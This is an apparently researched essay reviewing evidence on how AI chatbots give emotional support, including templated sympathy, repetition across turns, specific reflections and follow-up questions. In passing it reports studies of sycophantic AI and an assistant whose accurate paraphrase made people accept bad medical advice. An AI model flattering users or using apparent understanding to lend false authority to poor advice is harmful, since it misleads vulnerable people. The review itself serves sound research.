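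Every reply in both studies was a single answer to a stranger's post. Gueorguieva and colleagues told the models to act as a peer supporter and write an "appropriate and empathic response" of 100 to 150 words, while the freelancers had no target length. Having only one turn and at least 100 words to fill encourages a model to include sympathy, understanding and advice in the same reply. (GPT-4 Turbo exceeded the limit, averaging 234 words, the same as the freelancers.) The instruction came from an earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Large Language Models Produce Responses Perceived to be Empathic* (Lee, Suh and colleagues, 2024). *Large Language Models Produce Responses Perceived to be Empathic* tested about twenty models with various prompts and mentions in a footnote that all the replies followed a similar template. The three models kept for the study differed in punctuation,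 emojis and favourite words, so replies can follow a similar template even when their style differs.

Qwen3, from 2025, is the newest model in these counts. The rates for today's models could be higher or lower.

### Is a well-liked template a fault?

Following a template is arguably not a fault. Much human sympathy follows conventions too, and a condolence letter isn't worse for opening in the usual way. People with psychology degrees produced the template 40% of the time, perhaps because counselling courses teach something like it, which is to show that you understood and then help. Users also see only the replies to their own messages, so if a reply suits them, it hardly matters that many other people received one with the same outline. In the first study, 500 raters gave the models' replies between 4.14 and 4.20 out of 5 for empathy, compared with 3.71 for the freelancers' replies. Gueorguieva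 and colleagues say they mean "templated" as a description, not a criticism, and that the models may have picked up an effective set of behaviours.

It is plausible that people like the template, since the models use it and people like their replies, but these ratings don't show that. The models' replies also differ from the human ones in wording, polish and probably much else. Testing the template itself would require comparing replies from the same writer that do and don't follow it, and the paper reports empathy ratings only by writer.

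Raters may also like a reply that doesn't make its recipient feel understood. The raters were bystanders, and a bystander can find "whatever you're feeling right now is valid" kind, while the user with the dog may notice that the reply doesn't mention their father. Gueorguieva and colleagues did not ask the people who had written the posts, so we can't tell from their data whether those people would have felt understood. In experiments where recipients did rate AI replies, many felt heard, but those experiments didn't compare templated replies with others. A direct test would vary structure and specificity separately, as Replies D and E begin to do, and let the person who wrote the message judge.

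Using one structure for every situation may also mean ignoring some of what makes situations different. In one example from the paper, a user described flying into rages over a video game and hurting themselves. GPT-4 Turbo's reply is specific enough when it mentions the rage, the game and the self-harm and suggests time limits for gaming sessions. It then recommends breathing exercises, physical activity, positive self-talk, talking to someone trusted and professional help, which would suit almost anyone. The reply includes no question about what happens just before the rage starts.

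### Getting the same kind of reply again and again

Each rater in the first study read four to eight replies by a mix of writers, whereas a regular user might read hundreds from one model. Gueorguieva and colleagues expect users to notice the pattern after several interactions, and researchers have done some tests of this objection.

*Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue* (Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a tactic used in one turn came back in the next, using 322 emotional-support conversations between people and older models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2). The probability was 0.50 to 0.56 for the models and 0.27 for human supporters in a separate set of 50 conversations. Long replies contain more tactics, so some will recur by chance. But a model was much more likely to use a tactic if it had just used it than if it hadn't, while for people this made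 little difference. A standard measure of similarity in meaning showed almost no gap between models and people, so the models' extra repetition is in their tactics rather than their subject matter.

Users rated their experience of 69 of these conversations, and those whose conversations were more repetitive were less willing to use the system again (a correlation of −0.29, p = 0.017). This is the most direct evidence that repetition bothers users, but it is weak, because it was the only significant result among eight correlations and would not remain significant after a standard correction for multiple tests. *EmoHarbor* (2026), which tested models on simulated users, found that redundancy scores got markedly worse as conversations went on.

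Studies that followed people for weeks disagree about whether they come to feel less understood:

- Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had 2,028 British adults talk to versions of Llama 3.1 every weekday for four weeks. Perceived understanding, which included feeling connected to the AI, fell by 1.7 points a week on a 100-point scale. It fell in every condition, and faster with the versions that tried hardest to befriend people.
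- Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, had people discuss personal problems with GPT-4o in 12 sessions over three weeks. Feeling understood rose slightly, both with a version that agreed with them and with a neutral one from which the researchers had removed validating language.
- Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support*, gave 19 people a support app built on Claude Opus 4.8 for two weeks. Ratings of how well it understood them averaged 5.45 out of 7 and showed no reliable change.

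The Claude study is the most informative about generic replies because the researchers interviewed every participant afterwards and the model dates from May 2026. Fourteen of the 19 participants had received replies that felt generic or scripted, though ten also described personalised ones. Six said the suggestions seemed to come from a fixed pool. One participant was advised to try solitary leisure during a relationship conflict, where it "would only make things worse". Another shared less and less after getting repetitive advice. A third found the replies "almost identical" but grew to accept them. So people can notice the sameness and still give high ratings for understanding. However, the app was designed to move from exploring the problem to comforting to action in every conversation, so some of the sameness came from the app's design rather than from Claude.

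In *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026), a study of an exercise-coaching chatbot, the chatbot's empathy ratings rose slightly over the weeks while users' interest fell slightly. This hints at a similar split, but neither trend was statistically clear.

None of these longer studies varied how repetitive the replies were, so the decline in Kirk's trial could have come from boredom with the template or from the novelty of a daily chatbot wearing off. The objection that users see hundreds of replies has therefore been only partly tested. Models do repeat themselves and users do notice, but it isn't known whether this makes them feel less understood.

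### Why the replies converge

The best-supported explanation is that training on people's preferences tends to make a model's output less varied. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) gives a formula for the ideal result of this training, in which a reply's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by exp(R/β), where R is the reward and β sets how strongly training holds the model to its earlier behaviour.

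Suppose a model begins replies to bereaved people in two ways, equally often, and the first opening earns a reward of 1.0 and the second 0.8. If β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the first opening over the second by e² (about 7.4), and the model then uses it 88% of the time. If β is 0.05, the share rises to 98%, so a slight average preference among raters leads the model to begin nearly every such reply the same way.

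*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) shows that when people's tastes conflict, training on raters' preferences heavily over-represents the majority's. If most raters like to hear that their feelings are valid and a few can't stand it, nearly everyone will hear it. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising average reward is enough to narrow a model's output, even where several answers are equally good. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) describes research which found that raters also tend to prefer text to which a model already gave a high probability before this training. This would favour conventional sympathy from the start. But the same paper finds that a loss of variety isn't inevitable, and that some models' output is more varied than the data they should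 imitate.

None of these four papers is about sympathy, so applying their findings to it is an inference. Zhan and colleagues come closest to testing the explanation. They trained two small Qwen3 models with a reward only for high-quality counselling replies. Repetition of tactics from one turn to the next rose from 0.51 to 0.65 in one model and from 0.57 to 0.67 in the other. This fits the explanation, but the replies also grew from around 70 words to around 200, and longer replies have more tactics to repeat.

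The same experiments suggest that the models repeat tactics partly by default. When the researchers listed the ten tactics in the prompt, said which ones the supporter had already used and asked for others, repetition fell to 0.40 in both models without any training. The replies stayed about the same length.

Synthetic training data is a more speculative cause. Developers often train models on text that other models wrote, and *Diverse Preference Optimization* warns that uniform output can have lasting effects when reused as training data. Learning sympathy from one another would explain why three model families share a template, but they could also have learned it separately from the same human conventions. In Gueorguieva and colleagues' first study, the tactics the models used most were also the ones psychology graduates used most (correlations of 0.94 to 0.98), though the models used them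 more reliably. No experiment here separates the two explanations.

Safety caution is another plausible explanation, but it is also conjecture. A wrong guess about what someone feels might hurt them, so general validation is safer. Suggesting a therapist protects the developer as well as the user. A model that never claims personal experiences, such as losing a dog, has one fewer way to vary its replies. If caution were a major cause, models should follow the template more closely when someone writes about self-harm than when someone writes about a rude colleague. Data from the second study could be used to test this, since its posts came from forums on mental health and work, among others, but the published match rates are broken down only by writer.

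## Specific reflection: showing what was understood

Nearly all the AI replies in Gueorguieva and colleagues' first study contained some kind of reflection, a statement meant to show the user what the supporter understood. So to explain why only some of these replies feel generic, we need to look at the kind of reflection and whether it is accurate.

In their review of research on reflections in psychotherapy, Elliott and colleagues define a reflection by its purpose, so a clumsy or mistaken paraphrase still counts if the therapist meant it to convey understanding. They use "empathy" to mean the quality of the response. By their definitions, a therapist can reflect constantly without being very empathic.

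### Kinds of reflection

Counsellors sort reflections in two ways. Clara Hill's scheme sorts them by subject, separating restatements of what the person said or meant from reflections of feeling. Motivational interviewing, a counselling method for people who are unsure about changing a habit such as drinking, sorts them by how much the helper adds. A simple reflection adds little or nothing, while a complex one adds emphasis or a guess at something the person didn't say.

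The two distinctions cut across each other. Here are reflections that the user whose father's dog had died might receive:

| | Simple | Complex |
|---|---|---|
| Restatement | "She was the last thing of your dad's you had." | "As long as she was around, a bit of your dad was too." |
| Reflection of feeling | "You're heartbroken" (only if the user had written that) | "It sounds lonely, having everyone tell you she had a good life." |

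The user names no feelings, so any reflection of feeling has to be complex. Reply B ("This may feel like losing him again, and 'a good life' doesn't touch that") fits both rows because it is partly about what the dog meant to the user and partly about grief.

A helper can add a guess to a reflection, but Elliott and colleagues say it should stay within what the person is presumably able to be aware of. "Perhaps you're really grieving for the childhood you didn't have" would be an interpretation, a theory about the user that the user may have no way to check. Researchers differ on where reflection ends and interpretation begins. One well-known coding system counts deeper reflections as interpretations, while Hill's counts them as reflections. When researchers applied six such systems to the same therapy sessions, the results agreed only moderately.

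### A test of specificity

A simple test of specificity is whether someone could send a sentence to another user unchanged. The test works best on one sentence at a time.

In Reply A, "I'm so sorry for your loss" would suit any bereaved person, "Whatever you're feeling right now is valid" would suit a person in any emotional state, and "Be gentle with yourself" would suit someone who had failed a driving test. In Reply B, "This may feel like losing him again" fits only someone who has lost a man and then something connected with him, such as a widow selling her late husband's boat. The remark about "a good life" makes sense only if other people have offered that phrase as comfort, and very few users are in both situations.

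The test therefore measures degrees of specificity, roughly by how many other messages the sentence could answer. Human helpers' reflections vary a lot by this measure. *Rapport Building in Written Crisis Services* counted 387 paraphrases in 170 text conversations with crisis counsellors. Its examples range from "I can see how stressful this is", which would fit most people who contact a crisis service, to a remark that a particular woman does not seem able to listen to the help-seeker's needs.

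A reply can pass the test without showing much understanding. "I'm so sorry about your dad's dog, and so soon after March" contains three details from the message and wouldn't fit anyone else. But a program could produce it by inserting the details into a form letter, because the sentence doesn't connect them. Reply B shows more understanding because it connects the dog to the father. Scoring schemes that give credit for tracking details, as HEART's does, need a way to account for this difference. Passing the test also doesn't make a reflection accurate, since a wrong guess can be very specific.

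### Four hard cases

Parroting is the clearest case of high specificity with little understanding. "You had your dad's dog put down this morning, and he died in March" is accurate and specific to the user, but the user already knows it. When a counsellor repeats someone's words over the telephone, this at least shows that the counsellor was paying attention. But a language model can repeat a message effortlessly, and the user can see the original a few lines up.

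Restating the obvious can annoy people even in good therapy. *Managing Distress Over Time in Psychotherapy* analyses a session in which a client reacts badly to something the therapist has said. When the therapist asks whether it felt like arm-twisting, the client says no, "it's just so obvious what you're saying", and adds that of course it is true. The paper suggests that a therapist who states the obvious can sound formulaic. Still, people sometimes like hearing their own words. Repeating a well-chosen word from the user's message, such as "last", can show which part the supporter thought mattered.

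A confident wrong guess does a different kind of harm. Suppose the reply to the dog message was "You must feel so guilty about ending her life." A user who felt no guilt would have to deal with an accusation, and a user who did feel guilty might read it as agreement that they did something wrong. Elliott and colleagues recommend making a reflection more tentative the further it goes from what the person said. "This may feel like losing him again" follows that advice, but the second half of Reply B, about the friends' comfort, is an unhedged guess.

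It is harder to judge when to name a feeling the user has not admitted, because a correct guess can help so much. Someone who has nursed a sick dog for months may be partly relieved when the care ends, and ashamed of that relief. If a supporter names the relief kindly, the user may feel better understood than any restatement could make them feel. If the supporter guesses wrong or speaks too early, the user may feel exposed or insulted. Under Hill's scheme, therapists can infer feelings from a client's face and manner, but a text-based model has only the words, so it has less evidence for the same guess.

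Conversation analysts, who study recorded conversations in detail, say that an empathic response describes the other person's experience and acknowledges that person as the authority on it. "You're relieved" only describes the experience. "Some people feel relieved as well as sad, and then feel bad about it" lets the user take up the suggestion or ignore it. This wording is much less specific, but it may still be better when the guess is delicate.

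The last case is a feeling that rests on a doubtful belief. The user might write, "I killed her. I should have waited." A supporter can answer "You keep thinking you did it too soon" without agreeing that it was too soon. Saying "You let her down, and that's so painful" accepts the belief along with the feeling. Saying "That's not true, you did the right thing" rejects the belief and skips the feeling, which is roughly what the user's friends have been doing. A chatbot also can't know that the user did the right thing, because it never saw the dog.

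*Safeguarding the Therapeutic Alliance* describes a similar distinction in psychotherapy. In supportive disagreement, the therapist looks for common ground with the client's perspective and validates the emotional experience. In unsupportive disagreement, the therapist holds a different view, dismisses the client's claim as unrealistic and claims to know the client's life better than the client does. Clients respond to this with irritation and anger. So a supporter can validate what people feel without agreeing with them, though separating the two takes careful wording and matters much more when the belief is delusional.

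### Does reflecting more help?

If reflection makes people feel understood, and feeling understood helps, therapists who reflect more might get better results. Elliott and colleagues tested this with a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 39 studies, covering 43 groups of clients, with 2,710 clients and at least 573 therapists in total. In most of the studies, observers used recordings or transcripts to mark which of the therapist's turns contained a reflection. The researchers then correlated the presence or rate of reflections with some measure of effectiveness, which gave 214 separate effects.

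| When the studies measured effectiveness | Effects | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| During the session (for example, what the client said next) | 136 | 0.02 |
| Just after the session | 11 | 0.01 |
| After the whole treatment | 67 | 0.03 |

A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, so these correlations show almost no relationship. Complex reflections did no better than simple ones. Elliott and colleagues suggest this may be because therapists who speculate more are also wrong more often. Reflections of a client's wish to change (0.12) and summaries of several things the client had said (0.15) did slightly better, but neither result was statistically significant. The findings were less encouraging in an older review of 14 studies, where eight found no association with outcome, five found a negative one and one found a positive one.

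When a study reported only that its result was not significant, the researchers entered a correlation of exactly 0. This was a reasonable way to handle missing numbers, but it pushes the average towards zero and makes the studies look more alike than they may be. But they also saw signs of bias in the opposite direction and thought that even 0.02 might be too high.

The null result contrasts with an earlier, much more positive one. In *Therapist empathy and client outcome*, Elliott, Bohart and colleagues (2018) pooled 82 groups with 6,138 clients and found that ratings of a therapist's empathy correlated with the outcome of therapy at 0.28 (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.33). Empathy is therefore associated with about 8% of the variation in outcomes (the correlation squared). This effect is moderate, but respectable for a single feature of therapy.

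Both findings can be true because they rest on different measures. Two therapists might each make 20 reflections in an hour, with 15 of the first therapist's fitting what the client meant but only five of the second's. A coder who counts reflections would give both a score of 20, but their clients would probably rate their empathy very differently. If reflections help only when they fit, ratings of empathy will predict the outcome but counts will not.

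This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it directly. Elliott and colleagues found no quantitative research on how skilfully therapists deliver reflections. Other explanations could also contribute. Therapists may reflect more when a client is struggling, which would hide a real benefit. Clients who are getting better may also think more highly of their therapist, which would inflate the 0.28. Clients in the few qualitative studies on this question made clear that reflections aren't the only way for a therapist to seem empathic.

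In the 2018 analysis, ratings of empathy by clients, observers or therapists predicted outcomes better than tests of how accurately the therapist understood the client. Accuracy alone may not be enough, because a therapist can guess a feeling correctly and never mention it, or mention it so badly that the client feels judged. The result fits Reis and Shaver's emphasis on perception.

Too much empathy can make a therapist less helpful. *Empathy Regulation in Clinical Science* (Nook and Zaki, 2026) describes a treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder in which a client who fears germs holds a doorknob and then doesn't wash. A therapist who shares too much of the client's panic may let the client stop early or offer reassurance, which relieves both of them but undoes the exercise. Nook and Zaki recommend that the therapist share less of the feeling and work harder to understand it. A reflection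 can convey that understanding without the therapist sharing the panic.

The biggest weakness of the null result as evidence about feeling heard is that few of the studies measured anything like it. Most of the recent research concerns motivational interviewing for drug and alcohol problems, where success often means that the client talks about changing or drinks less. The closest measure comes from studies in which clients listened to recordings of their own sessions and rated how helpful particular responses had been. The average correlation in those studies was 0.04, but with only 144 clients, the confidence interval runs from −0.19 to 0.27.

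In the experiment reported in *Effects of Empathic Paraphrasing*, people talked about a real conflict in their lives to an interviewer who alternated between paraphrasing their feelings and perceptions and only taking notes. After the paraphrases, people felt better and spoke more quietly and slowly in their next answers. But to the researchers' surprise, their heart rate and skin conductance indicated that they were more physically aroused, so calming down doesn't explain why they felt better. The experiment compared paraphrasing only with note-taking, so it doesn't show whether a specific paraphrase helps more than general sympathy.

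### The empathy sequence

Elliott and colleagues think researchers started counting reflections before they knew what made one good. They propose studying the whole exchange, which they call an empathy sequence. Their account draws on 21 conversation-analytic studies of psychotherapy, covering about 1,150 stretches of talk. The first three steps match how people build common ground in Roos and colleagues' account: one person tells the other something, the other shows an understanding of it, and the first confirms or corrects that understanding. In therapy, the client gives the therapist an opening by showing how they feel about something distressing. After the therapist shows an understanding, the client may reject it without saying so outright. In a fourth step, the therapist adjusts to the rejection.

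Elliott and colleagues illustrate the sequence with two extracts from the therapy of a client they call Paula. In the successful extract, from near the end of treatment, Paula has started to stand up for herself after years of withdrawing. She says she has been "a little bit on the aggressive side of things" and worries about whether she can take control without going too far. Then she adds, tentatively, that it is coming along all right, and she nods slowly as the therapist nods with her.

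The therapist answers immediately. She sums up what Paula has said as a healthy balance between standing up for herself and doing it too aggressively, then plays down the fear by saying that Paula isn't putting off everyone she meets. Paula starts agreeing before the therapist has finished, and they nod in time with each other. The summary stays close to Paula's own description but also brings together the two things she was torn between. The therapist supports Paula's feeling without taking it over and leaves her room to disagree.

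In the failed extract, from the sixth session, the therapist tries to explain Paula's feelings of failure with an ambitious guess about how she criticises herself. Paula doesn't answer. Then she sighs deeply, stays silent for another 8.8 seconds, says "no" and gets ready to give her own explanation. Elliott and colleagues say a therapist trained in conversation analysis would probably have recognised the first silence and the sigh as disagreement, well before the "no".

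Paula did well in therapy overall, so one wrong guess can't have done much harm. What happens after the guess may matter more. In *Active retreating*, Horvath, Watkins and colleagues (2013) studied 70 moments in 15 videotaped sessions when a client disagreed with a therapist's account of the client's experience, and described how the therapists then worked to get back on the client's side. A good repair can restore trust and closeness, according to *Discursive angles on the relationship in psychotherapy*. A bad one makes things worse, and *Emotion Talk in Psychotherapy*, a review of conversation-analytic research, gives the example of a therapist who defends the original guess with words like "no I mean, I thought that's what you were saying".

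An AI would face the same choice. Suppose the user answers Reply B with "I guess. Mostly I keep thinking that I picked the day." The "I guess" is lukewarm, and the rest is a correction. Replying "I only meant that she was your last link to your dad" would defend the model's guess. The model could instead write "I was thinking about your dad, and you're stuck on having had to choose," which admits the mistake and takes up what the user has just said. Elliott and colleagues advise therapists to do this, treating hesitation and half-hearted agreement as signs that they have missed something.

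A model that communicates in text has less information than Paula's therapist had. It can't hear a sigh, and a user who doesn't reply for ten minutes may be hurt or just busy. It relies on users to write corrections, which some do and others presumably don't bother to do. Specific reflections at least make correction possible, whereas Reply A contains almost nothing to correct.

Conversation analysts judge a reflection successful if the client accepts it and the work of therapy moves forward. This is a sensible standard for a single moment in a conversation, although people also agree with things out of politeness. The sequence describes well how two people reach an understanding, but nobody has shown that clients whose therapists complete more of these sequences end up better off.

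### Evidence from AI systems

People seem to look for similar signs of understanding when the supporter is a machine. Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*, interviewed 21 American chatbot users in summer 2025 and asked them to define empathy, first in general and then in a chatbot. Participants thought a chatbot showed understanding when it went beyond repeating their words, addressed their thoughts, situation or emotions in depth, remembered details they had mentioned, or recognised feelings they had not stated.

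Most participants thought that sharing a feeling and really caring were essential to human empathy and impossible for an AI, but they could still find an AI's understanding meaningful. This supports the conjecture that knowing an AI wrote a reply weakens a specific reflection less than it weakens sympathy, since participants made the same distinction. However, the evidence is limited to what 21 people said when researchers asked them to reflect on their experience. All of them had already perceived empathy in a chatbot, so the study excluded people who find chatbots hollow. The interviews also revealed a drawback, since participants said that this kind of understanding led them to disclose more sensitive information than they otherwise would have.

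Participants in *SENSE-7* (2025), a study of longer conversations with AI systems, similarly contrasted an empathic chatbot with one that was "reciting / quoting the web". They also pointed out that it is sometimes more empathic to ask a question first than to answer based on assumptions, so going beyond the user's words isn't always welcome.

In *Listening and Mirroring* (Gomez, Khan and colleagues, 2026), twenty people wore virtual-reality headsets and talked to an animated counsellor whose words came from GPT-4o mini. Each person had four short conversations, which varied in whether the counsellor was "verbally attuned" and whether it copied the person's facial expressions, head tilts and posture. The attuned counsellor's instructions were to reflect each answer briefly, recognise the emotion or personal value behind it and refer to details the person had given. The neutral counsellor's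 instructions were to be professional and stick to the task. Both versions asked follow-up questions.

After each conversation, participants rated the counsellor on 12 traits such as warm, responsive and caring, which the researchers combined into an empathy score.

| | No copying of movements | Copying of movements |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral words | 42.0 | 46.8 |
| Attuned words | 50.9 | 51.7 |

Attuned wording raised the empathy score by about 7 points on average (p = 0.013), roughly half the typical spread in people's ratings. The effect size was a partial eta squared of 0.28, meaning that wording accounted for 28% of the variation left after the analysis removed the effect of the other factor and some people's tendency to give higher ratings than others. Removing that tendency makes the effect look larger than the raw difference does. Copying people's movements had no significant effect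 on the empathy score.

Some comments suggest that the details mattered. One participant wrote that the counsellor "used specific words I used" and that "this made me feel seen", which is some evidence for repeating a few of a person's own words. Another said that the responses "were actually related to what I was saying before". People in all conditions also complained that the counsellor interrupted them or started talking while they were pausing to think. This may explain why even the attuned counsellor averaged only about 12 out of 21, the middle of the scale, on a short check of how attuned it seemed.

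But the experiment can't show that specificity was responsible. The attuned counsellor's instructions also called for validation, light reassurance, and nonjudgmental and collaborative language, any of which could have raised the score. The conversations used moderately personal questions from a standard getting-acquainted exercise, so participants weren't necessarily upset. The sample was also small, with 20 people, though each tried all four versions.

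*Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants* comes closer to isolating the effect of paraphrasing. Participants put medical questions to an automated assistant, which paraphrased each question either well or badly and then gave bad advice. The median rating of how well the assistant had understood was 6.5 out of 7 after a good paraphrase and 4 after a bad one. Participants took the bad advice in 54 of 128 trials, and 33 of those 54 came after a good paraphrase. The evidence that a good paraphrase made people more likely to take the advice is weaker than it looks, because the paper reports a p-value of 0.04 but its test result corresponds to a two-sided p-value of about 0.08. If the effect is real, people treat an accurate paraphrase as a sign that the advice is sound, though it is evidence only that the assistant understood the question.

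That experiment varied how accurate the paraphrase was, and none of these studies varied specificity alone. For a fair test of specificity, researchers could collect messages from people in similar trouble, such as the recent death of a pet, and have a model write a reply to each message containing a reflection. Half of the people would get the reply to their own message, and the rest would get a reply to someone else's, edited only to remove details that were plainly false for them. Warmth, length and structure would then be about the same in both groups. Participants would rate how well understood they felt by the reply they received.

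## Follow-up questions

A supporter who isn't sure what a user means can guess, with a complex reflection, or ask. In Reply C, the supporter makes a guess about a second loss, then asks, "What was she like with your dad?" Supporters also ask questions for other reasons, and some have little to do with what the user wrote.

### What a question is for

| What the question does | Example for the user with the dog |
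|---|---|
| Opens the story | "What was she like with your dad?" |
| Explores a feeling | "What's been the hardest part of today?" |
| Checks an understanding | "So it's a bit like losing him again?" |
| Assesses risk | "Are you having any thoughts of suicide?" |
| Offers a service | "Would you like some tips for coping with grief?" |

Only the first three show interest in what the user said. A risk question can show concern for the user's safety, and it is the right question when a message hints at danger, but a supporter would ask anyone in much the same words. Offering tips is more considerate than giving five unasked, but the offer is about what the chatbot could do next and would suit any sad message equally well.

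The wording also matters. "Did your dad have her for long?" picks up the same detail as Reply C's question, but it is closed, so the user can answer "yes" and the supporter has to think of something else to say. A stock closing question, such as "Would you like to share more about how you're feeling?", invites a longer answer but fits every message and leaves the user to work out where to begin. Reply C's question gives them a place to start, but it assumes that they saw the dog and their father together and want to think about it today, which may be wrong.

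Closed questions can still be useful. Dehl, Edginton and Midgley (2025), in *Therapists' questions in short term psychoanalytic psychotherapy with depressed adolescents*, sorted 618 questions that three therapists asked in nine sessions. Nearly three quarters were yes/no questions, but only 30% were requests for information. The most common purpose (45%) was to have the patient confirm something.

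Psychiatrists often check their understanding with a statement that begins with "so", according to *The effect of questions used by psychiatrists on therapeutic alliance and adherence*. For example, "So you keep going back to having picked the day" reflects what the person said and asks whether that is right. Patients can hear such statements as empathy. The statements may strengthen the relationship, or psychiatrists may use them more with patients they already understand well.

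### How often models ask

*A Computational Framework for Behavioral Assessment of LLM Therapists* (Chiu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) provided early evidence that models ask too few questions. The researchers told GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models to act as therapists in transcripts of real sessions and in conversations with simulated clients. A program labelled the techniques in each reply. The researchers compared the results with 259 conversations by human therapists that earlier work had classed as high or low quality.

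High-quality human therapists asked about clients' experiences more often than low-quality ones (by 9.9 percentage points), asked about emotions a little more often (3.2 points) and offered solutions less often (9.2 points). Compared with the average human therapist, GPT-4 asked about experiences 14.2 points less often and about emotions 9.5 points less often, and it offered solutions 31.9 points more often. On all three measures, GPT-4 differed from the average human therapist more than the low-quality therapists did.

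The labelling program was fairly inaccurate, and the larger Llama 2 model's replies did not contain fewer questions about experiences than people's replies did. The low rate also depended partly on the instructions. When Chiu and colleagues changed them to encourage such questions, the share of GPT-4's replies that contained one rose from 29.9% to 57.0%, but the questions became less common in the smaller Llama 2 model's replies.

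Scholich, Barr and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots*, had seventeen licensed therapists type replies to each message in two scenarios. They gave the same messages to chatbots available in May 2024, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Sonnet and the companion app Replika. In one scenario, a man was caught between his girlfriend and his family. In the other, someone described depression and social anxiety and then suicidal thoughts.

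| Average over both scenarios | Therapists | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Asked the person to elaborate | 6.6 times | 3.4 times |
| Made a suggestion | 3.0 times | 7.4 times |
| Reassured | 0.2 times | 1.6 times |
| Words written | 393 | 1,415 |

The chatbots wrote more than three times as much as the therapists and asked for elaboration about half as often. One therapist objected that a chatbot had told the man that love conquers all when nobody knew whether he had met his girlfriend last week or three years ago. The therapists also wanted the chatbots to phrase advice as a question, such as "have you considered…?" This is gentler than an instruction, but it is still advice, so counting question marks would overstate how often a chatbot tries to learn more about the person.

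The scenarios were scripted, so the next message was the same whatever the therapists or chatbots asked. This makes the scenarios a poor test of follow-up questions, because neither group ever got an answer it could use.

*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) examines questions as a way of building common ground. It distinguishes follow-up questions from clarifying questions, which try to prevent a misunderstanding of what someone has already said. One test is to put "OK" in front of the question. "OK, what was she like with your dad?" sounds natural, so it is a follow-up, while "OK, do you mean this March?" sounds odd, which suggests it is a clarifying question.

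The researchers took 100 conversations from ESConv, the dataset of supportive chats between crowdworkers. At each of the supporter's turns, they gave GPT-3.5 the conversation so far and had it write the next message. In one conversation, a help-seeker was leaving for a new job, and their friends were upset about it. The human supporter asked whether the help-seeker was happy about the job, while GPT-3.5 wrote that it could understand why this would make them feel down, then offered reassurance.

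Follow-up questions made up 27.9% of the human supporters' messages and 10.8% of GPT-3.5's. The human supporters asked clarifying questions in 3% of their messages, and GPT-3.5 never did. GPT-3.5 also tended to ask follow-up questions at different times than people did. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, it agreed with the human supporters at 0.12 about when to ask one, compared with 0.36 between people. Since even people agree only moderately on when to ask, a difference from one particular supporter isn't necessarily a mistake.

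### What preference training did to questions

An older variant of GPT-3.5 asked follow-up questions in 29.4% of its messages, about as often as people did. This made Shaikh and colleagues suspect the later stages of training, so they trained a small open model, Mistral 7B, and saved ten versions of it during each stage. Training on examples of good replies made no clear difference to how well the model's questions matched people's. Preference training, which uses pairs of preferred and rejected replies, made the match worse the longer it went on (a correlation of −0.70 for follow-ups). The share of messages with a follow-up fell from 20% to 16%, though the margins of error overlap.

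One possible reason is in the preference data, where questions appeared in 13.8% of the preferred replies and 18.4% of the rejected ones. That gap is small, but a slight average preference can change a model's behavior a lot. The preference could arise because raters usually judge two replies on the spot, when a reply with advice looks more complete than one with a question. The benefit of a good question comes one turn later, when the user's answer can help the supporter understand them better.

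This is plausible, but the preference data covered all kinds of requests, and someone who asks for a recipe may reasonably prefer the recipe to a question. It would be a mistake to assume that someone who is grieving has the same preference.

Shaikh and colleagues also tried telling GPT-3.5 to ask more questions. Follow-ups rose to 42.3% of its messages, one and a half times the human rate. The researchers call this overeager and say the instructions hardly improved where the model asked questions. That last judgment seems a little harsh for follow-ups, since agreement with people rose from 0.12 to 0.26, but for clarifying questions agreement was slightly worse than chance.

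All these counts come from models released in 2024 or earlier, and today's models may well ask more questions. One reason to doubt this is that the template Gueorguieva and colleagues found, which has no place for questions, still fitted most replies from Qwen3, a 2025 model. But developers can make a model ask more with a line of instructions, so how often models ask now matters less than whether extra questions would make anyone feel better understood.

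### Do people like being asked?

The best-known evidence for asking questions comes from conversations between strangers. Huang, Yeomans and colleagues (2017), in *It Doesn't Hurt to Ask*, found that people liked conversation partners more when those partners asked more questions, especially follow-up questions. In one experiment, pairs of strangers chatted online to get to know each other, and the researchers told one person in each pair to ask either many questions or few. Those told to ask many came across to their partners as more responsive, the quality that Reis and Shaver put at the centre of feeling understood. Huang and colleagues also found that speed daters who asked more follow-up questions got more second dates.

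The speed-dating result is disputed. Kluger and Malloy (2019) reanalysed the data in *Question Asking as a Dyadic Behavior* and came to different conclusions. The original researchers replied in *It helps to ask* that the reanalysis had tested the wrong variables and ignored results from their other studies. A later independent audit, reported in *Correction to "It doesn't hurt to ask"*, found minor reporting errors that changed none of the conclusions. The experiments are better evidence than the speed dates, because people who ask a lot of questions on a date may also be charming in other ways.

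Even if the finding is solid, it may not carry over to a distressed user and a chatbot. The strangers had agreed to get acquainted. In an earlier version of the paper, the researchers suggest that questions work by getting people to talk about themselves, which they enjoy. Talking about a dog who died this morning may be a relief, but it may also be exhausting. A stranger who asks a question also gives up a turn to talk about themselves, which isn't true of a language model. Liking someone is also different from feeling understood by them. The user with the dog has already said something painful and may want a sign that it was understood before saying more.

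The earlier version also reports that third-party observers did not like the question-askers any better. If the same is true of emotional support, the observer ratings that dominate research on AI empathy will undervalue questions, because observers read the questions but don't answer them.

Research on psychotherapy deals with people in distress, and its results are less encouraging. In *The use of questions in psychotherapy*, Williams (2023) reviewed studies of what happens just after therapists ask questions and found mixed results. Questions, particularly open ones, were associated with clients expressing and exploring their emotions more. But they were also associated with clients seeing the therapist as less empathic and less helpful, and with sessions feeling less smooth.

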